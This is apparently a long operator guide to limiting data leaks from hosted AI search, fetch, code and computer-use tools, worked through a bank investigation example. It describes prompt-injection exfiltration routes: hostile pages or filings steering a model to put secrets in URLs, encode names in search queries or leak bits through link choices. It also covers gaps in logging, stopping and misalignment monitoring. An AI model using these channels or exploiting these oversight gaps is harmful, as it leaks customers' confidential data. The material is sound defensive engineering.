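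This blocks the salary upload that no schema could catch. But a query can still leave the container. With the newer web tools, a program inside it can use Anthropic's servers, which have internet access, to run a search or fetch a page. The program can't open a connection itself, and the web tools' own limits still apply.

OpenAI's containers also start without network access. OpenAI's *Shell* describes two steps for enabling it:

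1. An administrator adds hosts to the organisation's allowlist in OpenAI's dashboard.
2. The developer names the hosts that this particular container needs in the request's `network_policy`.

Suppose the organisation's list has `pypi.org` (the main public collection of Python packages) and `github.com`. A request that names only `pypi.org` can reach only `pypi.org`. A request that also names the bank's own server fails outright, because that server isn't on the list. A request with no network policy gets no network access, whatever the administrator has allowed.

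Developers who forget the first step see errors, but some got errors even after completing it. In the forum thread *Responses API Outage*, a developer who had set both lists still got server errors from late February 2026. In April another developer tried six hosts from inside a container and reached none. That developer found that the container could reach the internet only through a proxy (a relay server that forwards requests), which wasn't responding. OpenAI deployed a fix, but one GitHub address still failed in a test on 4 May.

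When the proxy broke that spring, the container lost its connection and did not gain a wider one. This was bad for anyone who relied on the feature, but it is mildly reassuring about the limit. The evidence is mixed, though, because the thread also mentions a user who reached an allowed host by going around the proxy. The second developer tried the same thing without success.

Once network access is on, data can be sent to any host on the allowlist. OpenAI tells operators to allow only domains that attackers cannot use to receive stolen data, but its own sample list includes `github.com`, where anyone can open an account and receive files. In Managed Agents, the switch that allows package managers opens 36 hosts at once, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Anthropic maintains that list and can change it. An operator that needs one Python package would do better to allow only the two hosts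 that supply it.

In Managed Agents, if an operator adds a site to `allowed_hosts` so that the agent can search it, the agent's shell can also connect to that site and submit forms or post data there. Anthropic warns that on some websites, even a request to fetch a page can change something. The operator can narrow the search tool further with the tool's own domain list, but cannot use `allowed_hosts` to allow a site for search while blocking it for the shell.

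If a hosted program has to log in to the bank's supplier database, the operator can register the key with OpenAI as a domain secret. The model and the program handle only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and OpenAI's software swaps in the real key when a request goes to the approved domain. If a hostile page persuades the model to print the key, the model can print only the placeholder. OpenAI's sample sends the placeholder to httpbin.org, a test site that repeats back the headers it receives, so the operator can use it to check whether the real value stays hidden. A domain secret doesn't protect the data that the program fetches with the key.

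### Settings for the whole organisation

Organisation-wide settings cover cases where a developer forgets a domain list or deletes it to get a demonstration working. Anthropic notes in a 2026 edition of its search guide that an administrator must enable web search in the Anthropic Console before developers can use it. According to an August 2025 edition, a request can narrow the organisation's domain list but cannot extend it, and Anthropic rejects requests that conflict with that list.

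The search can use only domains that are on both the organisation's list and the request's list. OpenAI's container policy also has these two lists, and it requires every domain in the request to be on the organisation's list. The organisation's list therefore limits the damage that a mistake in one application can do, which is a good reason to keep it short even when individual developers find that annoying.

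These lists cover different tools in different products. In the Claude apps that employees use directly, an organisation's list of allowed network hosts applies to web fetching and shell commands, but not to web search. In Managed Agents, `allowed_hosts` covers search as well, so an administrator who knows one product can easily misjudge what the list covers in the other.

### A research assistant with two sites

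Suppose the bank wants an assistant that looks up suppliers on two British sites, the Companies House register and The Gazette, which publishes official notices such as insolvencies. It should also be able to run calculations, without a network connection. At Anthropic, the tools part of the request could be:

```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "web_search_20250305",
      "name": "web_search",
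      "max_uses": 8,
      "allowed_domains": [
        "find-and-update.company-information.service.gov.uk",
        "thegazette.co.uk"
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "web_fetch_20250910",
      "name": "web_fetch",
      "max_uses": 10,
      "max_content_tokens": 20000,
      "allowed_domains": [
        "find-and-update.company-information.service.gov.uk",
        "thegazette.co.uk"
      ],
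      "url_sources": {
        "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "code_execution_20250825",
      "name": "code_execution"
    }
  ]
}
```

The list uses the long address for Companies House because `gov.uk` would cover all of its subdomains, including those of local councils. Search and fetch each need their own copy of the list, because a limit on one does not affect the other.

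The bank also deliberately uses the older tool versions, because a program in the container can't start a search with them. But the bank gives up the filtering that newer versions offer.

The `url_sources` setting concerns where the addresses the tool fetches can come from. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of its guide to web fetching, says the tool will fetch only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, a client tool's result, or an earlier search or fetch result. This blocks a well-known trick in which a hostile page contains instructions for the model to add a secret to the end of a web address and open it. The tool won't fetch the complete address because it hasn't appeared in any of those places.

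A client tool can undo the protection by accident. If the bank later adds a tool that runs the model's code and prints the output, the model could print an invented address, which would then count as a tool result. Excluding client tool results prevents this. Addresses that appear only in the system prompt don't count either, so the assistant can't open the two home pages if a developer puts them only there.

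The configuration prevents the assistant from reading an attacker's website or fetching an address it has made up, and prevents its code from uploading files. It also limits the assistant to 8 searches and 10 fetches per user message. The fetch tool refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or key, unless that credential was in the system prompt or in the text of a user's message.

The biggest gap in these settings is the search query, which can name the customer under investigation without violating any of them. Anthropic already has the name from the prompt, but the query also sends it to whoever runs the search index. As the earlier count showed, one query can hold an encryption key, and this assistant can make eight. Code execution makes the leak harder to recognise, because the model can scramble the name in the container and copy the result into a query.

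Fetching leaves a smaller risk. If a hostile page on an allowed site contained 1,024 links, the model's choice of one would reveal log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to anyone who can read that site's logs. Ten fetches would reveal 100 bits, which is far too few for a 256-bit key but more than enough for an account number. An attacker would need both a page on one of the two sites and access to its logs, which seems unlikely here. It would be much more likely if the list included a site that lets the public host pages.

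The two sites can also contain hostile text. Companies write much of their own filings, and a supplier with something to hide could include a sentence addressed to AI models. The domain list restricts which sites the model can read, but it doesn't filter what is on their pages. Finally, the caps restart with each new message, so an employee who asks fifty questions gives the assistant up to 400 searches. If the bank cares about the daily total, it has to count the searches itself.

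With OpenAI's tools, the bank could allow the same two domains, turn off live access and omit the container's network policy. The assistant would then not visit the sites, but the cached register might be out of date, and the assistant could still write any text in its query.

The best remedy is outside the tool settings. The model can't put a name in a query if it never receives it. The bank can give the research assistant only the supplier's details, then compare the findings with the customer's file in a separate request that has no search tool. This won't work for every task, since sometimes the employee wants to search for the link between the two names.

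### When hosted limits are enough

The case for hosted limits is strongest for running code. A bank that runs model-written code itself has to build a container, cut off its network access, keep the software patched and keep one customer's files out of another's session. Plenty of operators would skip some of that, or run the code on a server that already holds their database passwords. Anthropic and OpenAI both turn network access off by default when they host the code, so an operator gets that protection without setting anything up.

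Providers can also apply rules that depend on the whole conversation. Before an incident, few operators would think to copy Anthropic's rule about web addresses, and those who did would have to record where each address came from and watch for tools that repeat the model's own words.

However, the bank can use only the settings Anthropic provides. It can limit the model to two sites and eight searches, but it can't forbid the use of customer names or block tool calls until the compliance team has opened a case. The refusal of addresses that seem to contain credentials does check content, but Anthropic decides what counts as a credential, and the bank can't add customer names to the check. Managed Agents comes closer because it can make a tool's calls wait for confirmation, but by default it lets them run.

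The operator also depends on how the provider interprets its settings. The entry `example.com` covers subdomains in one Anthropic list and excludes them in another, and updating the date in a tool's type can change what calls the tool. A careful developer can learn these rules from the documentation but has to reread it with each new version, and a mistake in a blocklist may produce no error.

For calculations on data that the provider may hold anyway, hosted code execution is the better choice for most operators. Whether hosted search is suitable depends on what else is in the model's input. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warned in a mid-2026 edition against using web fetch where the model handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data, and advised operators worried about leaks to disable it, cap its uses or restrict its domains. Capping uses and restricting domains suits an assistant that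 works with public supplier names. In the investigation, a single query could tip somebody off, so the bank should keep the hosted container but replace the hosted search with one run through its own code.

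## Read the record of hosted calls and find where a request can be stopped

Operators who keep hosted search can still read most of what it did. The calls run on the provider's machines, but Anthropic and OpenAI both return a record of them. The record usually arrives too late to stop anything, and it leaves out most of the reasoning that led to each call.

### One response, block by block

Anthropic returns a direct hosted call as a pair of blocks. The `server_tool_use` block holds the tool's name, its input and an identifier that starts with `srvtoolu_`. The result block repeats that identifier so software can match the two.

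In Anthropic's sample response, the model looks up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The table adds the thinking block that current models often put first.

| Block | What the operator learns | When it arrives in a stream |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | By default, only that the model reasoned | Before the search |
| Text | The model is about to search for Shannon's birth date | Before the search |
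| `server_tool_use` | The exact query, "claude shannon birth date" | Before the results, perhaps just as the search starts |
| `web_search_tool_result` | Each page's address, title and last update, but not its text | After the search |
| Text with a citation | The answer, and up to 150 characters of the page it cites | After the search |
| Usage and stop reason | The number of searches, and why the model stopped | After the search |

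The last column applies only if the operator streams the response, receiving each piece as the model generates it. Otherwise the whole response arrives after the search.

In the bank's ownership investigation, the blocks would show the exact text of all six queries in order, including the fourth, which names the customer. The compliance team could also see which pages came back.

The bank could not see what the model read on those pages. Anthropic encrypts the text of search results, and the operator has to send it back unchanged in later requests or those requests fail. If a hostile sentence in a search result led the model to add the customer's name, the bank would have the page's address but not the sentence. An employee could open the page, but its owner may have changed it by then. Web fetch leaves better evidence because Anthropic returns the fetched page's text in readable form.

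For hosted code, Anthropic returns the command, its output, any error messages and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. It also returns identifiers for files the command saved in a designated output directory. Files saved anywhere else stay in the container. To inspect one, the operator can reuse the container within 30 days and ask the model to copy it into the output directory.

### What OpenAI adds on request

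OpenAI's search items usually include the queries, but the operator has to ask for further details. OpenAI provides an `include` field for this:

```json
{
  "include": [
    "web_search_call.action.sources",
    "file_search_call.results",
    "code_interpreter_call.outputs"
  ]
}
```

These options add the sources of a web search, the passages found by a file search, and the code interpreter's output. OpenAI also accepts `web_search_call.results` but doesn't describe what it adds, so an operator would have to test it to find out. `reasoning.encrypted_content` returns the reasoning in encrypted form, which is no use to an investigator.

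A developer who forgot the list can send it later when retrieving a stored response, according to OpenAI's *Get a model response*. That won't help an operator that has told OpenAI not to store its responses.

### Calls made from inside a container

The record also includes the searches that programs make in recent versions of Anthropic's web search. By default, Anthropic returns a call block and a result block for each search, with a `caller` field that identifies the code run that made it.

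The operator can turn this record off, perhaps without realizing it. From version 20260318 of web search, setting `response_inclusion` to `"excluded"` removes both blocks for any search whose program has finished. The searches still run, and the operator pays for the same number of tokens. Leaving the setting at `"full"` keeps the record.

The program's output is harder to read. Anthropic's Ruby library defines a type of code result for programs that handle web search results, in which the standard output is encrypted but the error messages and return code are readable. The bank could therefore see what a program searched for and which pages it found, but not what it passed on to the model.

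### Can a summary stand in for the reasoning?

Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that current models return thinking blocks with no readable text unless the operator sets `display` to `"summarized"`. Each block also has a signature, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The bank could store this copy for every search but couldn't read it.

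A different model writes the summaries. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas, but they may omit a detail an investigator needs. For example, two pages of reasoning before the fourth search might include one sentence about adding the customer's name to narrow the results. A summary that covers only the search for the parent company's shareholders would be accurate but would omit the sentence the bank needs.

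Sometimes there is no reasoning summary to read. Claude can skip thinking on a simple request, and Anthropic may redact part of the reasoning for safety, leaving a block with no readable text. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer may not work, since several current models might refuse.

Some models also write progress updates between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. An update comes directly before the call it introduces, even when that call is hosted, so it is easy to compare with the query. A beta setting, `display: "updates"`, returns a summary of these updates while keeping the reasoning hidden. But the model writes them for the person watching and can skip any of them. It also writes fewer in long chains of calls, where an investigator would probably want them most.

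Full access to the reasoning wouldn't settle the matter either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Summaries are useful for choosing which odd queries to investigate first, but they are poor evidence that a query was harmless. The bank should judge that from the query itself.

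### Where a request can stop

An operator can block a hosted call only if the request stops after the model generates the call and before the provider runs it. Most of the documented stops don't reliably happen at that point.

| Stop | What triggers it | What has happened to the hosted call |
|---|---|---|
| `pause_turn` (Anthropic) | A long loop reaches its limit | Earlier calls have run, but the last may be waiting |
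| Mixed turn (Anthropic) | The model calls a client tool and a hosted tool together | It is waiting |
| Closing the connection | The operator | Unclear |
| Cancelling a background response (OpenAI) | The operator | Unclear |
| Steering (OpenAI) | A new message from the user | It finishes if it has already started |
| Misalignment monitoring (OpenAI) | OpenAI's software flags the conversation | It may already have finished |

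#### Pauses in a long loop

`pause_turn` means that the provider's loop reached its limit on rounds, not that a safety check stopped the request. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives the default limit as 10 rounds per request, with a higher limit for batch requests.

The bank's six searches would finish without a pause, even though one names the customer. The two-site research assistant, with its 8 searches and 10 fetches, would pause after the tenth round if it made one call per round, even if every call were harmless.

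A paused response can end with a hosted call that hasn't run yet. Anthropic runs the call at the start of the next request, so the operator can prevent it by not sending that request. If the operator removes the tool and continues, the API returns an error. Anthropic also lets developers modify a paused response to interrupt the conversation, but on current models the API may reject a request if the edit comes before a thinking block.

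#### Mixed turns

If the model calls a client tool and a hosted tool in the same group, Anthropic holds the hosted call and returns both calls to the operator. The only sign of the hold is a `server_tool_use` block with no matching result. Anthropic runs the hosted call after the operator runs the client tool and sends back its result.

Anthropic points out that a standard tool loop doesn't need to detect the waiting call. But a loop that returns the client tool's result without checking also lets the hosted call go ahead. The bank should check for waiting calls before it sends the follow-up request.

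If the bank finds the customer's name in a waiting query, it has to abandon the turn and start again without the search tool. It can't add a message objecting to the search or leave the tool out of the follow-up, because either change causes an error.

The bank can't rely on this stop, because the model decides whether to make the two calls together. The bank could create a harmless client tool and tell the model to call it alongside every search, but the model might not comply. The bank also can't force the call on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.2, which reject any request that forces tool use.

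When a hosted program pauses for a client tool, Anthropic gives the operator about four minutes to run or refuse the call before the program receives a timeout error. Claude typically retries the call after a timeout, so an approval process that takes an hour would produce repeated requests and no result. The program doesn't pause for searches it makes with Anthropic's own tool.

#### Closing a stream or cancelling a job

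Suppose the bank streams the response and its code recognises the customer's name in the fourth query. The code could close the connection immediately, but neither provider promises that this would keep the query from reaching the search engine.

OpenAI's *Background mode* says to cancel an ordinary response by ending the connection, but doesn't explain what happens to a hosted call already under way. Anthropic's search guide shows the query arriving before the pause for the search, but doesn't cover disconnection. To stop that search, the bank's code would have to receive the query, check it and disconnect before the provider passed it on. The provider already has the query, so it will probably pass it on first. Disconnecting may still prevent the fifth and sixth searches.

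In background mode, which OpenAI designed for tasks that take several minutes, the response continues even if the connection drops, and the developer can reconnect later. To stop it, the operator has to send a separate cancellation request, and OpenAI doesn't say whether that stops a hosted call already in progress.

Even a status of "cancelled" may not be final. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, reported cancelling a GPT-4.1 job on Microsoft's Azure service within a second. The status showed as cancelled, but a few minutes later it changed to completed, and the full response was available. A volunteer moderator replied that cancellation was "best effort". This is one report about Azure from July 2025, and it doesn't mention hosted tools, but it is still a good reason to keep checking a cancelled job and to log anything it returns.

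#### Steering and OpenAI's own monitor

OpenAI is more explicit about steering, which lets a user send new instructions while a GPT-6 model is working. *Mid-turn steering* states that this does not cancel tools that have already started. OpenAI finishes any hosted work already running before it creates a new response with the user's instructions.

Tool-call limits apply separately to each of these responses. If `max_tool_calls` is 8 and the user steers the model after 5 calls, the model can make 8 more in the new response, for a total of 13. Even a message like "stop searching" may therefore raise the number of searches the model can make. Steering also requires a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions. OpenAI's *WebSocket events* notes that background mode doesn't work over a WebSocket, so the operator can't fall back on the background cancellation request.

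OpenAI runs the only stop in the table that responds to risk. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, such as a transfer of sensitive data. The software can use the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from operators. But the review runs alongside the task, so an action may be complete before the software flags it. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

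OpenAI can stop the conversation when the request uses persisted reasoning, a WebSocket or compaction (OpenAI's method for shortening long conversations). For other Responses API requests, it can only send an alert. The older Chat Completions API isn't covered.

### A procedure for logging

The bank can set up its log as follows:

1. Request the fullest record. At Anthropic, set `display` to `"summarized"` and leave `response_inclusion` at `"full"`. At OpenAI, send the `include` list and opt in to reasoning summaries. Turn on streaming so that alarms can go off before the response is complete.
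2. Save each response in full before other software discards any blocks. Store it with the time, the user, the case number, the model, the request and response IDs, and the tool settings, including version dates.
3. In an OpenAI stream, save each item when it is complete. OpenAI's *Streaming events* warns that encrypted reasoning may be incomplete when an item first appears. The developer guide *Responses API streaming* identifies `response.output_item.done` as the event after which an item is safe to store.
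4. Make one log entry per hosted call, with the tool, its input, its caller and the addresses it returned. Match calls to results by identifier, because a result can arrive in a later response. Keep every paused response too, since Anthropic's continuation contains only new material.
5. Compare the number of logged searches with Anthropic's `web_search_requests` count. If the count is higher, the log is probably missing calls, and somebody may have changed `response_inclusion`.
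6. Subscribe to OpenAI's `safety.alert.created` notifications and match each alert to its response ID. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* cautions that `request_paused` confirms only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the response stopped. The alerts are not a complete history, so they can't replace the bank's own log.

The bank's code should check each entry as it arrives and raise an alarm for patterns such as these:

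| Pattern | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| A query contains a name or account number from the customer's file | Confidential data has left the bank's control |
| A query contains a long string that isn't made of words | The model has encoded a key or a name |
| A program made a search when the bank allowed only direct calls | Someone changed the tool's version or settings |
| The model fetched a page outside the allowed domains | A limit did not hold |
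| The model made far more calls than the task normally needs | The model is stuck, or data is leaving in small pieces |
| A hosted call has no result | The call may be waiting, and the bank may still be able to refuse it |

The bank should put the most work into the check for customer names, because it already knows which names to protect. Exact matching will miss misspelled or encoded names, and common surnames will cause false alarms. The log will contain the names of customers under investigation, so the bank needs to restrict who can read it.

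When an alarm goes off, the code should close the stream and hold any follow-up request. It should also leave the hosted tool out of later requests in the same case until an employee has reviewed the log. For an OpenAI background response, the code also has to send a cancellation request, because closing the stream doesn't cancel the response.

These steps can prevent later calls, but they usually can't prevent the call that revealed the problem. Even with streaming, the search engine would probably have received the fourth query by the time the bank's code detected the customer's name. The bank can't retract that query, but it can use the log to see exactly what it disclosed.

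## Run the tools yourself

The bank has to run the search tool itself if it wants to refuse the fourth search before the search engine receives the customer's name. It can still use the provider's model, because a call to a client tool goes to the operator before the tool runs, even in the middle of hidden reasoning.

### Replacing hosted search

The bank can make the switch in five steps:

1. Remove the hosted search from the request, along with any other hosted tool that can reach the web. If both searches are available, the model can use the hosted one and bypass the bank's checks.
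2. Define a function for the same job, with as little free text as the task allows, and turn on strict mode.
3. When a call arrives, check its values in code.
4. Run the call with the checked values, or return an error that explains the refusal.
5. Send the outcome back to the model, and repeat until it answers.

For the ownership investigation, the function could look like this at Anthropic:

```json
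{
  "name": "search_companies",
  "description": "Search official UK sources for a company.",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "source": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["companies_house", "gazette"]
      },
      "query": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["source", "query"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The bank's code could pass approved queries to the two sites or search a copy of the register on the bank's own servers. If the bank instead buys results from a commercial search engine, the search company still receives every approved query.

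The bank also gets a better log by running the search itself, because its code can save the text of any page it retrieves, including a hostile sentence that changed the model's next query.

In exchange, the bank loses the hosted tools' protections, such as Anthropic's rule against fetching URLs the model has made up. A bank that writes its own page fetcher needs a similar rule. As OpenAI warns, a URL can carry a customer's email address to an attacker even if the model's database tool is read-only.

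### Checking the query in code

The function's `query` field accepts any text, so the bank's code has to do most of the work. In pseudocode, the check could be:

```python
FIELDS = {"source", "query"}
SOURCES = {"companies_house", "gazette"}
MAX_LENGTH = 80
MAX_SEARCHES = 8

def handle_search(args, case):
    if set(args) != FIELDS or args["source"] not in SOURCES:
        return error("Unknown field or source.")

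    # Remove invisible characters and extra spaces.
    query = clean(args["query"])

    if len(query) > MAX_LENGTH:
        return error("The query is too long.")

    # Customer names, account numbers and known keys.
    for term in case.protected_terms:
        if matches(query, term):
            alert(case, query)
            return error("The query contains restricted information.")

    # For example, a long run of mixed letters and digits.
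    if looks_encoded(query):
        alert(case, query)
        return error("The query must use ordinary words.")

    if case.searches >= MAX_SEARCHES:
        return error("This case has no searches left.")

    case.searches += 1
    return run_search(args["source"], query)
```

The first test repeats what strict mode should already guarantee, but it adds almost no overhead and still works if a developer turns strict mode off. The last line sends the cleaned query because, if the code checked a cleaned copy but sent the original, invisible characters could carry data past the check.

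Suppose the supplier is Northgate Foods and the customer under investigation is Daniel Marsh.

| Call | Strict schema | Bank's code |
|---|---|---|
| "Northgate Foods shareholders" | Valid | Runs the search |
| "Northgate Foods Daniel Marsh" | Valid | Refuses: protected name |
| A query of 300 characters | Valid | Refuses: too long |
| An encryption key in hexadecimal | Valid | Refuses: looks encoded |
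| The ninth search in the case | Valid | Refuses: no searches left |
| A search of some third source | Invalid, so the mask prevents it | Would refuse it too |

Anthropic's API rejects schemas that limit string length, and no provider's schemas can count earlier calls. Even if the provider supported a pattern that excluded Daniel Marsh, the pattern would put his name in a schema that Anthropic caches separately from the conversation.

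The check for names won't catch a description such as "the man who owns the bakery on Mill Lane", and it may miss a misspelled name. An encryption key is also short enough to fit within the length cap, so one could get through if the model disguises it well enough to pass the other tests.

A better design removes most of the free text. Companies House gives each company an eight-character number, so the bank could add a second function, `get_owners(company_number)`, that accepts only numbers from earlier results in the same case. If the last result listed ten companies, the model's choice among them would reveal at most about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). The model would need the free-text search only for the first link in the chain, and the other five lookups couldn't contain anybody's name. If an owner is a foreign company that the register doesn't cover, this method won't work, but the bank could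 allow a free-text search with an employee's approval.

OpenAI has a separate feature called Decisions for choices this narrow. The application lists every allowed action with its complete arguments, and the model picks one. The application still approves and performs that action.

### Running code in the operator's own sandbox

Replacing hosted code execution takes more work because the operator has to supply a safe place to run the code. OpenAI shows a function called `exec_py` with a single field, `code`, and strict mode turned on. The operator's helper function has to cap execution and apply the operator's permission rules. The sample program also stops after 20 responses and raises an error if the model calls any other tool.

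Scanning the code for forbidden commands is a weak check, since a program can assemble a command while it runs. The bank should rely on the sandbox for the important limits. The sandbox should have no passwords, no network access unless the task needs it, and a cap on time and memory. Each case should run in a fresh container.

The operator can sometimes use a tool the provider has already defined. With Anthropic's Bash tool, or OpenAI's shell tool in local mode, the bank uses the provider's format but runs the commands itself.

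The operator can also supply only the sandbox and let the provider run the agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes that keep files and code execution on infrastructure the operator controls, while Anthropic runs the agent loop. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes the same option.

The term "self-hosted" can mislead, because in OpenAI's sample session with a self-hosted sandbox and web search turned on, web search still runs on OpenAI's servers. An operator that chose this setup to control its queries would control the shell but not the web search. Even with a self-hosted sandbox, the Agents API doesn't support Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store the operator's data.

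### Computer use already runs on the operator's side

The operator's application already performs the clicks and keystrokes that the model requests through all three providers' standard computer-use tools. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* states this explicitly, and OpenAI's computer tool works the same way. Google's *Using tools with Gemini API* groups computer use with custom functions, which the developer's application handles.

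| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the actions | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Who defines the actions | Anthropic: 17 desktop tools, or 27 browser tools by default | OpenAI: nine types of action | Google: a predefined set |
| How to remove an action | Disable it by name and refuse it in code | Refuse it in code | Refuse it in code, or exclude it by name on the older Gemini 2.5 model |
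| What the provider adds | A scan of screenshots and page text for hostile instructions | Safety checks attached to some calls | A decision to allow, confirm or block |

The provider's fixed schema matters less here because the operator can check every action against the live screen. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model must open the pickup details for a parcel. The operator's code allows only screenshots and a left click on one control, and it checks the click's coordinates against the control's position. It checks the position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved. In another example, the model fills in a visitor badge, and the code lets it type only the name Mira.

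Anthropic's models often return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. If the bank asks an employee to approve only the first action, a later one could submit a form without approval. Anthropic therefore advises developers to ask for confirmation before each action. When an action fails, the code should skip the remaining ones and report each as not executed. The operator can also set `disable_parallel_tool_use` to make the model return one action at a time, but this adds round trips.

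Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes the limits on many inputs as "stated to Claude, not enforced by the API". For example, the model is told to wait at most 30 seconds between actions, but the operator's code has to reject a request to wait for an hour. The code also has to refuse addresses that don't use http or https, because a `file:` address might open a document on the operator's own machine.

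Google can attach a `safety_decision` to an action, but its basic sample program performs actions without reading that field, so a developer who copies the sample has to add the check. On Gemini 3 models, each action also has an `intent` field in which the model explains the action, such as clicking a search box to enter a destination. This helps a reviewer, although the model could leave something out.

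### Hosted browsers and agents are the exception

Some newer products run the browser or the whole agent for the operator. OpenAI offers a hosted browser through its Agents API. Google's Antigravity agent runs code, manages files and browses the web in a Linux sandbox on Google's servers. Anthropic offers neither its computer-use nor its browser toolset in Managed Agents.

Unlike the simpler hosted code tools, the hosted sandbox in OpenAI's Agents API and Google's agents allow outbound connections by default. A bank that moves to either product has to turn the network off or list the permitted hosts.

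These products also give developers back a little control. According to Google's *Antigravity agent*, developers can add hooks, small programs that check code and file operations inside Google's sandbox before they run. The documentation mentions only those two kinds of operation, so a hook may not be able to stop a web search.

Another option is to rent a browser from a company such as Browserbase. The operator's code still handles each action, but the bank has to check another supplier's data policy and network rules.

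### What an MCP approval covers

A remote MCP server belongs to a third party, so the operator can't run its tools itself, but the operator can still decide which calls the server receives. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it shares data with such a server. The operator receives a separate approval request for each call, with the tool's name and arguments, and the call waits for a response. The bank's code can apply the same tests it uses for a search query and then approve or reject the call.

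Developers can turn off approvals for the whole server or for selected tools by setting `require_approval` to `never`. OpenAI does this in its quickstart, which only searches public documentation, but advises developers to keep approvals when they share sensitive data. Developers can also use `allowed_tools` to import only the tools they need, so the model never receives the others.

Approving each call lets the bank control what is sent to the server, but not what the server's owner does with it. If the bank approves a call that looks up a company number, the owner could store the number or pass it to another company, and the bank would receive the same result either way. Once the data reaches the server, the server's own data policies apply. If the bank has asked OpenAI to keep its data in Europe, OpenAI can guarantee that only until it sends the data to the server.

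Approvals also don't filter what the server sends back. OpenAI puts the server's result straight into the model's input, and the result can contain hidden instructions. The server's list of tools can contain them too, and the model receives that list before there is any call to approve. The bank can save the list and compare it with later versions, but the comparison would miss a change in what a tool does if the owner left its description the same.

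OpenAI recommends MCP servers run by the company that provides the service, such as Stripe's own server for Stripe payments, over copies that another company hosts. The bank can get more control by having its own code connect to the MCP server and offer the server's tools to the model as ordinary functions. That code can then change the model's arguments before sending them and filter the result before the model receives it.

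Anthropic's Managed Agents has a similar approval setting, the `always_ask` policy. It pauses the session at each tool call and waits indefinitely for the operator to allow the call or deny it with an optional reason. The policy covers both MCP tools and Anthropic's own tools, so the bank could apply it to hosted web search and have its code check every query. This is probably the closest an operator can get to a client tool without running the search itself.

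Another policy, `auto`, lets Anthropic's server decide. Anthropic says the operator cannot override a denial, and the session asks for approval only when the server reaches no decision. The policy is off by default, and it wouldn't suit the bank, whose rules depend on which customer it is investigating.

### What it costs

The bank's six searches now take seven requests instead of one. If each extra round trip took half a second, the six would add three seconds, which hardly matters in an investigation but would annoy a customer in a live chat. Human approval, at two minutes per search, would add 12 minutes, so it makes sense to let code approve ordinary queries and send only the doubtful ones to an employee.

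Operators can reduce the delay by sending reasoning items back with each result. OpenAI reports that this lowers cost and latency for models like o3 and o4-mini because they can reuse their earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* says that taking several actions per turn also lets tasks finish in fewer calls and less time, but it gives no figures.

Hosted code execution is cheap. In May 2025 OpenAI charged $0.03 per code interpreter container, so 100,000 containers would have cost $3,000. An engineer to maintain a secure sandbox costs far more, so the bank should build its own sandbox only if it needs limits that the hosted container lacks. Hosted agents can cost much more than hosted containers because they use many tokens. Google estimates that a typical interaction with its managed agents uses 100,000 to 3 million tokens.

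The loss in quality is harder to estimate. A model trained on its provider's tools may do worse with unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) promotes a harness (the software that runs the loop around a model) "built correctly for OpenAI models". Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* says that frameworks designed for any model often leave some of a model's abilities unused.

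In OpenAI's launch announcement, the chief technology officer of Ciridae, an OpenAI customer, says that moving to the Agents API raised an evaluation score from 0.71 to 0.85 and cut latency by a factor of four. This is a testimonial, and Ciridae changed its whole agent setup, including how agents divide up work, so the figures don't measure how much a company would lose by replacing one hosted tool with its own. Measuring that would take a controlled comparison of the two tools with the same model and tasks.

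Some evidence suggests that the loss can be small. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes GPT-5.4 as designed to work with custom tools as well as the built-in one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends an ordinary function that accepts code instead of its own computer tool. Search may be different, because the bank's own search service would have to filter the results in place of Anthropic's. Before switching, the bank should run a few dozen past cases with both tools and compare the accuracy, time and cost.

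### What the provider still controls

The bank can now refuse each search before it runs, but it still can't read the reasoning behind the search. It also can't constrain how the model generates that reasoning, because strict mode applies only to the tool's arguments. If the model decides in its reasoning to bring the customer into the investigation, the bank finds out only when the customer's name appears in a call or in the answer.

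The provider also receives the tools' results, because they become part of the model's input. With computer use, these include page text and screenshots. OpenAI warns that setting `store` to false does not prevent all data retention. The bank can withhold a document from the model or black out part of a screenshot, but the model then has to work without that information. The bank would have to run an open-weight model to constrain the reasoning itself with a grammar.

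## Constrain tool calls inside the reasoning of a self-hosted model

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. If the bank runs such a model on its own machines, it controls the decoding loop and can mask any token, including tokens in the reasoning. But installing the model doesn't turn masking on. Common inference engines often leave the reasoning unmasked, and some serving software generates text without a mask when it can't build one.

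OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a good example because OpenAI has published their output format down to the token numbers. Newer open models format their responses differently, but an operator has to check the same things.

### Analysis, commentary and final

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the harmony format, in which the model's response is a series of messages, each with a header and content. The header names the message's author and channel. If the message is a tool call, the header also names the recipient, the tool that should receive it.

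| Channel | What normally goes there | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| `analysis` | Reasoning, and calls to the built-in browser and Python tools | The operator's software |
| `commentary` | Calls to the operator's own functions, and short notes about what the model will do next | The operator's software for calls, the user for notes |
| `final` | The answer | The user |

The model sometimes calls a built-in tool in `commentary` instead, so an operator can't find every browser call by watching one channel.

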